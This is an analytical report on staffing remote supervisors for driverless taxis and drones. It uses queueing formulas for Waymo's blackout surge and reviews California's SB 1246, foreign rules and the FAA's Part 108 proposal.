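Suppose that on an ordinary day each car sends one question an hour and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer it. The 3,000 cars then generate 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of work an hour, which is 25 hours of work, or enough to occupy 25 assistants. With 70 on duty, utilisation is 36 percent and hardly any car has to wait.

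Suppose the power fails where 1,000 of the cars are driving. The other 2,000 still occupy about 17 assistants, which leaves about 53 for the blackout. After an assistant answers, each of the 1,000 cars drives for four minutes, reaches another dark signal and sends another request.

Fifty-three assistants who take half a minute per answer need about 9.4 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. In that time, each car drives for four minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for the other 4.9 minutes.

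In general, if N cars share c assistants, each answer takes s minutes and a car drives for T minutes between questions, the average wait is

W = N × s / c − s − T.

The formula applies when there is so much work that every assistant is always busy. If the result is negative, there are enough assistants and any waits are short.

About 520 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting in the queue at any moment. The wait levels off at about five minutes because a waiting car cannot send a second request. Actual waits could be longer. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, and suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those from the staff shortage. Some of the 53 assistants might also not be certified to handle the incoming requests.

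The fleet had 43 cars per assistant both on an ordinary day and during the blackout. That ratio doesn't measure how often the cars request help or whether they all request it at once. If each car needs half a minute of help once an hour, one assistant could in principle keep up with 120 cars. If each car needs half a minute of help after every four minutes of driving, the limit is nine. The usual formula for how many machines one person can supervise also compares help time with driving time. A regulator who required one assistant for every 43 cars would have approved this company without learning whether its assistants could handle the blackout.

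### More staff, fewer questions, priorities or fewer cars

The same formula gives a rough comparison of the remedies.

| Change to the example | Average wait during the blackout |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 minutes |
| 20 more assistants | 2.3 minutes |
| Cars drive eight minutes between questions instead of four | 0.9 minutes |
| 100 cars that are blocking traffic get answers first | Almost none for them, 6.2 minutes for the other 900 |
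| 500 of the 1,000 cars leave the road | 0.2 minutes |

Extra staff help, but the company would need about 58 more, or 128 in all, to meet full demand, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. A company could instead keep trained people on call. In San Francisco, nearly four hours passed between the start of the main outage and the surge Waymo reported, which was probably long enough to bring some of them in. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company claims to have become better able to add staff in a crisis but has not said how many more people it could bring in.

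Waymo has concentrated on reducing the number of questions its cars send, which is more efficient. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more information and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also sets off an internal alert. Both changes came after the blackout, and there are no public figures from a comparable one to show how well they work.

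When the cars ask fewer questions, people also check fewer of their decisions. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants had kept a car from crossing when it should have waited. If they nearly always told it to go, the check mostly added delay. Waymo could find out from its logs by counting the answers that changed what the car would otherwise have done.

Priority rules shift waiting time to the cars that do the least harm by standing still. This does not shorten the average wait, but it is well worth doing if another car is blocking an ambulance. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system. Such a system works only if the company knows which cars need help most urgently, and on 20 December the people who knew were on hold. A hotline with dedicated staff would probably have helped the ambulance more than several extra assistants in the general pool.

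Withdrawing cars addresses the cause directly, but it has to start early. A car that is already waiting for an answer cannot leave until it gets one, and a car returning to the depot may have to cross several more dark junctions. Withdrawal also removes transport when people may badly need it, since the blackout disrupted public transit too. Zoox, which runs its own driverless taxis, described a rule of this kind in its letter to Markey. It says it tracks its assistants' utilisation in real time and will reduce the number of taxis available, call in more assistants or move work to another centre. This comes close to load-based staffing in both directions, because it adjusts both the number of taxis and the number of assistants. Zoox gave no threshold for these measures and no record of their use.

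Waymo tried early withdrawal in November 2026, when a storm approached the Bay Area. It reduced its fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco, and the water disabled another. Far fewer cars were stranded than in the blackout, but a flood and a power cut are too different for the comparison to prove much.

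Remote staff cannot solve every stoppage. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that holiday traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 trapped Waymo cars until some ran out of charge and blocked the road. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so somebody has to fetch it through the same traffic, which takes far longer than 30 seconds. A company therefore has to plan for a peak in demand for recovery crews as well as for remote staff. Otherwise, police officers and firefighters have to move the cars. In one earlier case, the highway patrol drove a stuck Waymo car off a motorway about half an hour after the call.

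At the March hearing, city supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of assistants to cars and the date by which it would have more capacity. The company declined to give either. The longest wait for an answer on the evening of 20 December would have been far more useful to them than the ratio. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute hold with the 30 seconds that he said the law requires. California's new regulations and Senate Bill 1246 both address the duties of remote staff.

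## Rules for the remote staff of driverless vehicles

A government can try to ensure that driverless cars have enough competent remote staff in several ways. It can require someone to watch each car, or to know enough about it to step in. It can limit the number of cars per person or set a deadline for staff to respond. It can also leave staffing to the company and fine it when a car blocks an ambulance. California's current rules combine several of these approaches. In 2026, its legislature also considered a fixed ratio of staff to cars but dropped the idea.

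### Why remote drivers need a permit and assistants do not

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules for autonomous vehicles that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the country. The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the regulations, an assistant may alert the car that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, but anyone who steers or brakes the car in real time counts as a remote driver.

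The California DMV first proposed a permit for every remote driver and remote assistant, but in the end required one only for remote drivers. They must have the right class of licence and a driving record much like that of a test driver. The DMV gave two reasons for exempting assistants. First, permits are meant to help it monitor driving records, and the car keeps control of the driving while an assistant advises it. Second, assistants change jobs often, so individual permits would burden the companies. The companies must still keep records of their assistants' driving licences.

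San Francisco had wanted permits for both jobs, according to a comment from its transport agency, the SFMTA. The school bus case in Austin gives the city's position some support, because a remote assistant's wrong answer led the car to pass the bus. The software was legally driving, but the correct action depended on the fact the assistant got wrong.

But a permit would probably not have prevented that mistake. A clean driving record shows that a person has obeyed traffic law, but it is weak evidence that they can interpret an unfamiliar street from camera images in a few seconds. Companies could test that skill directly by asking assistants questions about recorded scenes for which the correct answers are known.

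### Thirty seconds and the whole fleet

The duties towards emergency services come from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law. They took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the earlier 53-minute hold during the San Francisco blackout did not violate them.

The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires a company to run a telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on the road, and to monitor the status of each car continuously. A remote operator must answer the line within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Most cars also need a voice link that lets an official standing nearby reach someone just as quickly. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

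The company has the monitoring duty, and software can do most of it by logging where each car is and whether it is moving. The awareness duty falls on a person and is impossible to meet in Endsley's sense of the term, because nobody can perceive the surroundings of several hundred cars, understand them all and foresee what each will do next. The sensible reading is that the person answering must be able to find the right car quickly and learn its situation.

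The DMV can use telephone records to check the 30-second limit. Awareness is harder to check, but an inspector could adapt the method researchers use in simulators. The inspector would ring the line, name a junction, and ask which of the company's cars are there, why they have stopped and what they will do next. These questions correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and the inspector could compare the answers with the cars' records.

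Emergency officials may also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This reduces the work of remote staff during an emergency, because a car that never reaches a dark junction does not need help there. The rule works only if an official finds time to send the message while handling the emergency.

If a company's staff cannot keep up, the regulator can now reduce the number of cars. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary cut of half the fleet. The DMV can now order such a cut, limit hours or areas, or require a person in the vehicle under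 certain conditions.

However, the department may not notice a shortage of assistants in time. Companies must report each "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an assistant's answer and then drives on does not count. During the blackout, people had to retrieve only about 60 of Waymo's cars, so the shortage would hardly have shown in these figures.

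### How Senate Bill 1246 lost its ratio

Senator Dave Cortese introduced Senate Bill 1246 with the support of the service workers' union SEIU. According to his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?*, one aim of the bill was to "end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles". The March version required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times. By May the bill required one for every five, and by July it no longer set a ratio.

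| | March 2026 | May 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cars per remote worker | 3 | 5 | No limit |
| Who must be in the United States | Assistants, remote drivers and technicians | The same | Remote drivers |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum set by the DMV | Sent immediately; DMV guidelines for arrival |
| Penalty for too few remote staff | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation | None that a city can claim |

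Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so "monitoring" is inaccurate, though "dozens" is correct. The same confusion affects the main research legislators had. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cites a study in which Bogg and Birrell asked how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. By the committee's account, supervisors did best with five vehicles and could handle up to nine for a short time before they missed necessary interventions. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and intervene too often.

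Bogg and Birrell studied watching vehicles separately from helping or driving them. Their result is useful for a company whose staff watch a wall of screens, but it gives little guidance on how many questions an assistant can answer in an hour. If it did apply to assistants, it would be evidence against the bill's first version, which would have put everyone at the level where supervisors were underloaded.

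The committee recommended that the legislature strike the ratio. It noted that the same research had also found higher numbers of vehicles to be safe, and that a figure based on today's cars would soon be out of date. It also suggested waiting to see how companies complied with the new 30-second rule, as the industry's association had proposed. But that rule covers calls from police officers, firefighters and other officials. A company could answer all of those calls immediately while its cars waited ten minutes for an assistant, so compliance with the rule would not show whether the ratio was needed.

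Opponents raised similar objections to the other deadlines. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) quotes their argument that a technician cannot reach every incident within ten minutes in a state where some motorway exits are more than 60 miles apart. They were right about the motorways, although a shorter limit might have worked in city centres.

The legislature also narrowed the licence rule. The committee on transportation had objected that only California residents can get a Californian licence, so the bill would have shut other Americans out of the work. It also thought assistants did not need an American licence, because they do not drive. SEIU replied that the new jobs should stay in the country, since the cars replace drivers there. The final law requires only remote drivers to hold a licence valid for driving in California, so Waymo can keep using assistants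 in the Philippines. The law's opening findings still state that anyone giving "remote input" to a car must be in the United States, to avoid signal delays, but the law does not impose this requirement on assistants.

### What the signed law requires

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. It must also staff its operation so that remote drivers or assistants can "immediately respond" to every call or incident for which a car or an official requests them.

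The first provision is based on load, but it applies to the network, and the company calculates the peak load from its own hazard analysis. A company that had not considered a citywide power cut could comply while planning for too few sessions. The second provision requires a result without specifying how many people are needed to achieve it. The March version contained both this provision and the ratio, which the legislature later removed.

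This requirement is stricter on paper than any ratio, because it allows no waiting. But the law does not define "immediately", so how strict the requirement is in practice depends on how that word is interpreted and who checks. City attorneys can seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to send out a technician or to warn a city about a fleetwide failure, but not when it fails to have enough remote staff. For staffing, the company must certify that it complies before the DMV will renew its permit or let it expand. The law also excuses a company when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off its cars, which could easily happen in the same disaster that causes the surge.

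Companies will have to send the department quarterly records of how quickly their technicians arrived and how they responded to blocked roads, crashes and requests from officials. Earlier versions also required records of how many remote assistants were on duty. The final list includes neither that number nor how long cars waited for an answer.

A company can also owe up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation. This penalty addresses the outcome that matters most to a city, but it applies only once 30 minutes have passed since an official requested a technician. An official on hold has arguably not yet made that request, though a court might well treat the unanswered call as one, and the hold would breach the separate 30-second rule. Starting the clock when the official dialled would still have been simpler.

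The law deals better with recovery crews than with remote assistants. When the DMV writes its guidelines for technicians' arrival times, it must consider the size and concentration of the local fleet, whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once, the type of road, and the severity of the incident. This is close to a load-based standard, and the legislature could have given the DMV the same instruction for remote assistants.

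If a fleetwide failure could create a hazard, companies must also tell local emergency services immediately where the affected cars are. An earlier draft applied this to any event that might affect "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that officials could then be overwhelmed by notices about minor incidents, and the signed version refers to "a substantial number" of vehicles in one local area. The SFMTA had earlier suggested a more ambitious rule to the DMV, under which companies would submit an emergency plan setting out how vehicles and remote staff should perform in a natural disaster or a power cut. The regulator could then examine a company's assumptions before an emergency happened.

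### Germany, China, Japan and Britain

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. The duties begin when the vehicle gives a visible or audible signal. The supervisor must then assess the situation from the data the vehicle sends, and approve a manoeuvre only if it is safe.

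The vehicle must be able to operate safely in the meantime. If it cannot continue without breaking traffic law, it must reach a minimal risk condition and propose a way to proceed. It must also reject any instruction that would endanger people, and stop safely if it loses the radio connection. This resembles the German duty on drivers of level 3 cars, but a supervisor who sees only what the vehicle sends is unlikely to notice an "obvious" problem that the vehicle has missed. The arrangement therefore depends on how well the vehicle detects its own problems, and a supervisor must still be free to respond promptly.

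In its trial guidelines of December 2023, China's transport ministry allows fully autonomous taxis to use remote safety staff in designated areas, with the city government's consent, and requires at least one of these staff for every three vehicles. An inspector can check compliance by counting staff and vehicles. The first version of California's bill contained the same ratio.

Japan changed its Road Traffic Act in April 2023 to permit driverless services with a licence from the local public safety commission. The operator must appoint a supervisor, either in the vehicle or at a remote site with equipment for seeing and hearing what is happening around the vehicle. A remote supervisor must check that this equipment is working and end the automated operation immediately if it is not. The law therefore requires remote supervisors to monitor the equipment rather than the road. This is sensible,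 because a person who relies on alerts may not otherwise notice that the alerts have stopped. However, it still requires a person to watch for a rare fault, and an automatic alarm or stop would probably work better.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain plans to license companies to take responsibility for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, wanted these operators to oversee their vehicles and respond to problems, but did not expect them to monitor every journey constantly. They recommended that applicants show they are competent and explain how they would operate safely in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The details depend on regulations, so how strict the British approach is will depend largely on what officials accept as evidence.

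| Place | Main duty for remote operations | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Answer officials in 30 seconds with awareness of the fleet; from 2028, respond immediately to requests | Response time and awareness |
| Germany | Assess and act when the vehicle signals | Awareness duty |
| China | One remote worker for every three taxis | Ratio |
| Japan | Check that the remote equipment works and stop the service if it fails | Watching, mainly of the equipment |
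| Britain (planned) | Show that the company can oversee its vehicles safely | Outcome, tested through a licence |

### A driver in every car

A proposal in Minneapolis called instead for a human driver in every car. California's legislature has twice passed bills that would have required a human safety operator on board heavy autonomous vehicles, Assembly Bill 316 of 2023 and Assembly Bill 2286 of 2024. The governor vetoed both, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation.

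The proposal has advantages besides protecting jobs. A person in the seat can act without a network connection or a wait in a queue. During the San Francisco blackout, someone in each car could have looked both ways and driven through the junction, and firefighters could have asked that person directly to move the car.

The rule's weakness is in the hours between such events. If the driver must watch the road while the software drives, the city has restored constant monitoring and the problems that the Tempe crash exposed. If the driver may read until the car needs help, the rule solves the problem of stranded cars but adds little protection for a pedestrian whom the software has misjudged. The rule also removes most of the labour savings that make driverless taxis attractive to companies. California's power to require a person in the vehicle as a temporary restriction seems a better use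 of the idea. The DMV could apply it to a company whose cars keep getting stuck, and lift it once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

### What a ratio measures

A fixed ratio of staff to cars has several advantages. An inspector can count both at any time without access to secret data, and a company cannot argue about what the number means. A ratio also forces the company to hire before anything goes wrong, while a penalty for blocking an ambulance comes too late to help the patient. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to publish how often their cars signal for help. Without that data, outsiders cannot check a more refined rule, so a crude ratio that they can check may be worth more.

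A strict enough staffing ratio would have worked even in the blackout. In the queue example, one assistant could keep up with nine cars at dark junctions, so one assistant for every five cars, or every three, would have been more than enough.

If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were running, the company would need 1,000 remote workers on duty under the March version of the bill and 600 under the May version, instead of about 70. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At the March ratio of one worker for every three cars, a service that ran day and night would therefore need 1.4 full-time remote workers per car. Parking part of the fleet at night would lower that figure.

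Those workers would also have almost nothing to do. In the earlier example, each car raises one half-minute question an hour, so a person responsible for three cars would be busy for 90 seconds an hour. The company would have to give them other work or tell them to watch the cars. A strict ratio therefore tends to bring back constant monitoring, even if the law doesn't require it.

A ratio also gives a company no reason to improve its cars. Two companies with the same ratio comply equally, even if one company's cars request help every five minutes and the other's twice a day. A limit on requests per hour or per mile would reward the second company, but outsiders could not check compliance while the industry keeps those figures secret.

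### What a standard has to specify

Performance standards avoid these problems by setting the required result and letting each company decide how to achieve it. But they can require a result that no company can guarantee. The 30-second rule is an example, because calls arrive at random and no number of staff can ensure that every caller gets an answer in time.

Telephone companies have long used a formula for this, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. Let a be the average number of people who would be busy if nobody had to wait, which is the number of calls per hour times the length of a call in hours. Let c be the number of people on duty. As long as c is larger than a, the chance that a caller finds everyone busy is

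C = B / (S + B), where B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. If an average call takes s minutes, the chance of waiting longer than t minutes is

C × e^(−(c − a) × t / s).

Suppose that an average call to the emergency line takes ten minutes, because the operator has to find the car and stay on the line until it moves, and that there is one call an hour on an ordinary day and 20 an hour in a citywide emergency. These figures are not unreasonable, since San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls on the day of the blackout.

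| People on the line | Callers who wait over 30 seconds, ordinary day | Callers who wait over 30 seconds, emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | The queue keeps growing |
| 2 | 1% | The queue keeps growing |
| 4 | Almost none | 64% |
| 6 | Almost none | 13% |
| 8 | Almost none | 2% |

A company with two people answering calls would have excellent annual statistics even though it would fail completely on the evening of the emergency the law was written for. In the emergency column, an average of only 3.3 people are busy, but a staff of four still leaves most callers waiting because calls bunch together. A usable standard therefore has to specify the emergency a company must be able to handle and the share of calls it must answer in time, neither of which California's law specifies.

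The regulator also needs a way to check before an emergency whether a company would meet the standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar question about the reactor company NuScale, which wanted to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. The commission's usual table of minimum crews did not cover such a plant. NuScale tested its proposed crew in a control-room simulator, choosing scenarios that would create a high workload. It first planned for six licensed operators. After further trials it proposed three, and the commission approved the smaller crew in 2021.

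The approval still set a number of operators, which an inspector can check. But that number came from testing the whole system, including the displays and the automation, under deliberately difficult conditions. The smaller crew was also easier to justify because the reactor can shut down and cool itself without an operator's help in the accidents it is designed for. For the same reason, a taxi that can always pull over to a safe place would justify a smaller remote staff than one that stops in the middle of junctions.

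The comparison with nuclear crews is limited because a nuclear crew looks after a fixed set of machines whose faults engineers have studied for decades, while a taxi company adds cars and cities every few months. A crew that knows it is in a trial will also be more alert than one five hours into a quiet night shift. Simulated trials are good at showing that a crew is too small, but they are much weaker evidence that a crew is large enough for every emergency.

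An early draft of California's regulations partly took this approach. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the draft would have required manufacturers to assess a maximum number of vehicles, presumably the number each remote worker could support, and describe it to the DMV. The company would have chosen this ratio, and the DMV would have needed a trial to check it.

Such a trial would be fairly easy to run because remote assistants already work at screens. The DMV could choose a past emergency and have the company replay the cars' requests at the rate they would have arrived, on an ordinary evening and without warning the staff. The DMV would record how long the cars waited and how many answers were wrong, since staff who hurry may keep the waits short by guessing. A separate team would have to handle real requests during the trial.

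The result can then set the limit on cars. In the formula for the queue, the average wait depends on the number of cars N, the number of assistants c, the time per answer s and the driving time between questions T. Solving it for the number of cars per assistant at the longest acceptable average wait W gives

N / c = (W + s + T) / s.

If each answer takes half a minute, cars drive for four minutes between questions and the average wait is half a minute, the limit is ten cars per assistant. If the company improves its software so that the cars drive for eight minutes between questions, the limit rises to 18. Inspectors could count cars and assistants as easily as under a fixed ratio, but each company would have its own limit and could raise it by making its cars need less help.

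The limit would apply to the cars in the affected area, and a company could meet it by calling in staff or by withdrawing cars as the emergency develops. The trial would have to include those measures too, because a company that plans to call in 50 people may reach only ten.

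## Drones supervised by a flight coordinator

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, such as parcel deliveries and inspections of power lines. The draft would bar a company from giving one person more drones than that person can manage safely. It sets no maximum number, whereas California's legislators were debating how many cars one remote worker may handle. By early December 2026, the FAA had not published a final version.

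### From a pilot who watches to a coordinator who oversees

Most commercial drone flights in the United States come under Part 107, an older rule from 2016. Part 107 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires the remote pilot to have a certificate and to be able to see the drone throughout the flight without binoculars. Either the pilot or a second person, the visual observer, must watch the drone and the sky around it. Nobody may act as pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time.

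These duties still apply when the flight is automated. According to the National Academies, the pilot must be able to take direct command even of a preprogrammed flight, to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft. This constant monitoring limits how far a drone can go. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that an inspection may stretch for dozens of miles. Companies that want to fly that far now need a case-by-case waiver from the FAA.

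Part 108 would divide the pilot's job between an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. The supervisor would be "the final authority" on the safety and security of all of an operator's drones, according to the training company Pilot Institute, and could qualify through training, experience or expertise. The NAAA, the association of American agricultural pilots, describes the coordinator's role as tactical oversight of individual aircraft.

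Accounts of the proposal differ on whether every operation needs a coordinator. The NAAA understood that each operator must have one, while Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes coordinators as people companies appoint "where needed" to monitor flights and intervene if necessary. A coordinator with several drones cannot watch each of them continuously, so the job is closer to an awareness duty than to constant monitoring.

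Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation that a certificate "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation", because the drones would fly themselves with little or no human involvement. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the official term for a drone and its equipment.)

That reason is less convincing than it sounds, because a new pilot can get a certificate under Part 107 without a flying test. The pilot must instead pass a written test on subjects such as airspace, weather and regulations. A coordinator who decides whether to turn a drone back before a storm needs much of the same knowledge, even without touching the controls.

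The FAA would make the company responsible for training its flight coordinators. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) lists the required subjects, including the drones' speed, altitude and equipment and the rules for flying over people or in controlled airspace. Only people the company has qualified and authorised could direct flights. Company training can cover the exact system the staff will use, which a general test cannot. But a company saves money by training coordinators quickly, so the FAA would have to inspect the training.

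### Who sets the number of drones

Section 108.210(b) of the proposal limits each coordinator's workload. According to Nilsson, a company must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions, as judged by FAA-approved standards. The company would therefore propose the number and the FAA would review it. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA would evaluate case by case any plans for one person to fly several drones.

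The words "emergency conditions" make this a form of load-based staffing. As with California's 30-second rule, the staffing level depends heavily on which emergency the company has to plan for. A company that plans for one drone with a failing motor will assign many more drones to each coordinator than one that plans for a thunderstorm over its whole delivery area.

Under the proposal, a company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 delivery drones active at once, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that these limits apply to the permit, not to each coordinator. A company could presumably operate 100 drones with five coordinators, or with two if it persuaded the FAA that two were enough.

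Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts consider the draft's treatment of supervision inconsistent, since in certain cases one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet with only broad organisational control. The same outlet's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the FAA for promising "scalable" operations without defining the term, and suggests that it mean at least 50 drones under simultaneous control. This definition would make the term clearer, but the suggestion includes no evidence that controlling 50 drones at once is safe.

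Woolpert's *Part 108*, a mapping company's guide to the proposal, lists compulsory rest periods and limits on duty time among the requirements for staff. Both reduce fatigue, but even a rested coordinator can have too many drones to handle when the weather worsens.

### A final rule under review

The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and took comments until 6 October. It received more than 3,000 comments, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). A presidential order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, but the FAA missed it and reopened the comment period twice, as DroneXL (2026) reported.

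On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final text of its Part 108 rule to the White House office that reviews federal regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The text was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The final text is not public, so nobody outside the government can yet tell what has changed. When the FAA reopened comments in January 2026 with the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, it asked about right-of-way and about devices that make aircraft electronically visible. Those provisions are therefore the most likely to differ from the draft. The notice gives less reason to expect a change in the coordinator's role.

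### Which aircraft gives way

Part 107 requires a drone to give way to every other aircraft. The August 2025 draft would require a drone to yield to aircraft taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, and to any aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out. In much of the low-altitude airspace, an aircraft that does not broadcast would have to keep clear of the drone. DroneXL calls this the most contested provision in the proposal.

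Using a flight coordinator also changes who watches for other aircraft. A visual observer under Part 107 can see a crop-spraying plane whether or not it has a transmitter, but a distant coordinator can see it only if the plane broadcasts its position or the drone carries equipment to detect it. Otherwise, only the plane's pilot can prevent a collision, by spotting a small drone while flying low over a field.

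FAA guidance allows pilots about 12.5 seconds to see an object, recognise that they will hit it, decide what to do and move the aircraft. At 60 metres per second, a plausible speed for a spraying plane, the aircraft covers 750 metres in that time. At that distance, a drone one metre wide looks about a seventh as wide as the full moon (4.6 minutes of arc), and the pilot would have to be looking in the right direction at that moment. If the two are approaching head-on, the drone's own speed means the pilot would have to see it from even farther away.

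The agricultural pilots' objection is therefore strong. NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the provisions would "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry association VAI, reports that more than 100 VAI members endorsed or resubmitted the association's 19 pages of comments. VAI wants drones to always yield to aircraft with people on board.

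One practical argument for the FAA's approach is that drones can detect a broadcast with a light, cheap receiver, while finding a silent aircraft takes radar, cameras or microphones, which cost more and are less reliable. The draft would also give pilots a reason to carry a transmitter. An FAA advisory committee recommended a similar rule in 2022. But if an aircraft has no transmitter, or its transmitter has failed without warning, the pilot and passengers would lose the protection of the old rule.

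The business-aviation association NBAA (2025) proposed that every aircraft, including drones, should be electronically visible, with small portable devices as an alternative to full ADS-B equipment. It also wanted the FAA to drop a special provision for drones within 50 feet of structures such as power lines, which it considered unnecessary if every aircraft can be detected. Universal visibility would suit remote supervision best because the coordinator's display would show nearly all the traffic, although someone would still have to plan for devices that run out of battery.

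### Operators who want to steer

Part 108 assumes that drones have a simplified interface. The coordinator might send a drone home, tell it to land or choose another route, but would not normally steer it with a joystick. Woolpert explains that the interface reduces the coordinator's mental load because it requires little input.

This suits a delivery company, but some operators want manual control. An inspector may need to look behind a particular insulator on a pylon, and a rescue team may have to follow a person through woodland. They can steer by hand today, even beyond the line of sight if they have a waiver. Nilsson expects operators to move to Part 108 as those waivers expire. Those who want manual control object to this partly on safety grounds, because a person with full control could improvise when the software has no suitable manoeuvre.

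The FAA's position follows from its view of the coordinator. It drops the pilot's certificate because drones fly themselves, so it would be inconsistent to expect coordinators to fly them in the hardest situations. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice also applies, because someone who steers a drone by hand twice a year is unlikely to do it well in an emergency. A remote operator also sees the picture with a delay.

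*Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005) describes an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots controlled one or two simulated drones manually, with an autopilot, or with spoken alerts. Both kinds of automation improved overall performance. The autopilot also made the pilots better at searching for targets, because they no longer had to steer at the same time. These results support the FAA's preference for automation in ordinary flight, though the experiment did not test situations the automation could not handle.

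Manual control also means that while a coordinator steers one of several drones for five minutes, nobody oversees the rest. A sensible compromise would allow manual control only to a trained operator who has one drone or first hands the others to a colleague. The inspector and the rescue team usually work with a single drone anyway.

### The fan-out estimate

A company that has to justify a number of drones to the FAA needs a way to estimate it. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. Each machine takes up this share of the person's time:

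interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time).

The number of machines is the inverse of that share, which simplifies to

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention. During those ten minutes, the coordinator can attend to 20 other drones, so one coordinator can supervise 21. If gusty winds cut the neglect time to two minutes, the coordinator can supervise only five.

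Twenty-one drones is the most one coordinator could supervise in theory, and a reasonable assignment is smaller. Each drone needs 30 seconds of attention in every cycle of ten and a half minutes, so 21 drones would keep the coordinator busy 100 percent of the time. That works only if each drone needs help exactly when the coordinator finishes with the previous one, but in practice requests bunch together.

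The table uses a standard queueing model to show how much this matters. It assumes one coordinator and the same average times, but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Drones per coordinator | Utilisation, good weather | Average wait, good weather | Utilisation, bad weather | Average wait, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7 seconds | 80% | 37 seconds |
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds | 99% | 2.5 minutes |
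| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds | 100% | 5 minutes |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds | 100% | 8 minutes |

With 21 drones in good weather, a request waits 95 seconds on average, although the coordinator is idle 13 percent of the time. In bad weather the wait is eight minutes, four times as long as a drone can safely go without attention in those conditions. Bad weather also affects the whole fleet at once, much as the power cut affected Waymo's taxis. A taxi can stand still while it waits, but a drone has to land or else drain its battery by hovering or circling.

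The danger of the wait depends on whether the drones can land safely by themselves. If they can, a coordinator with 15 drones loses some deliveries in a storm but probably no aircraft. Otherwise, the company must land most of the drones before the storm arrives or limit each coordinator to as many as one person can handle during it.

### Waiting and regaining awareness

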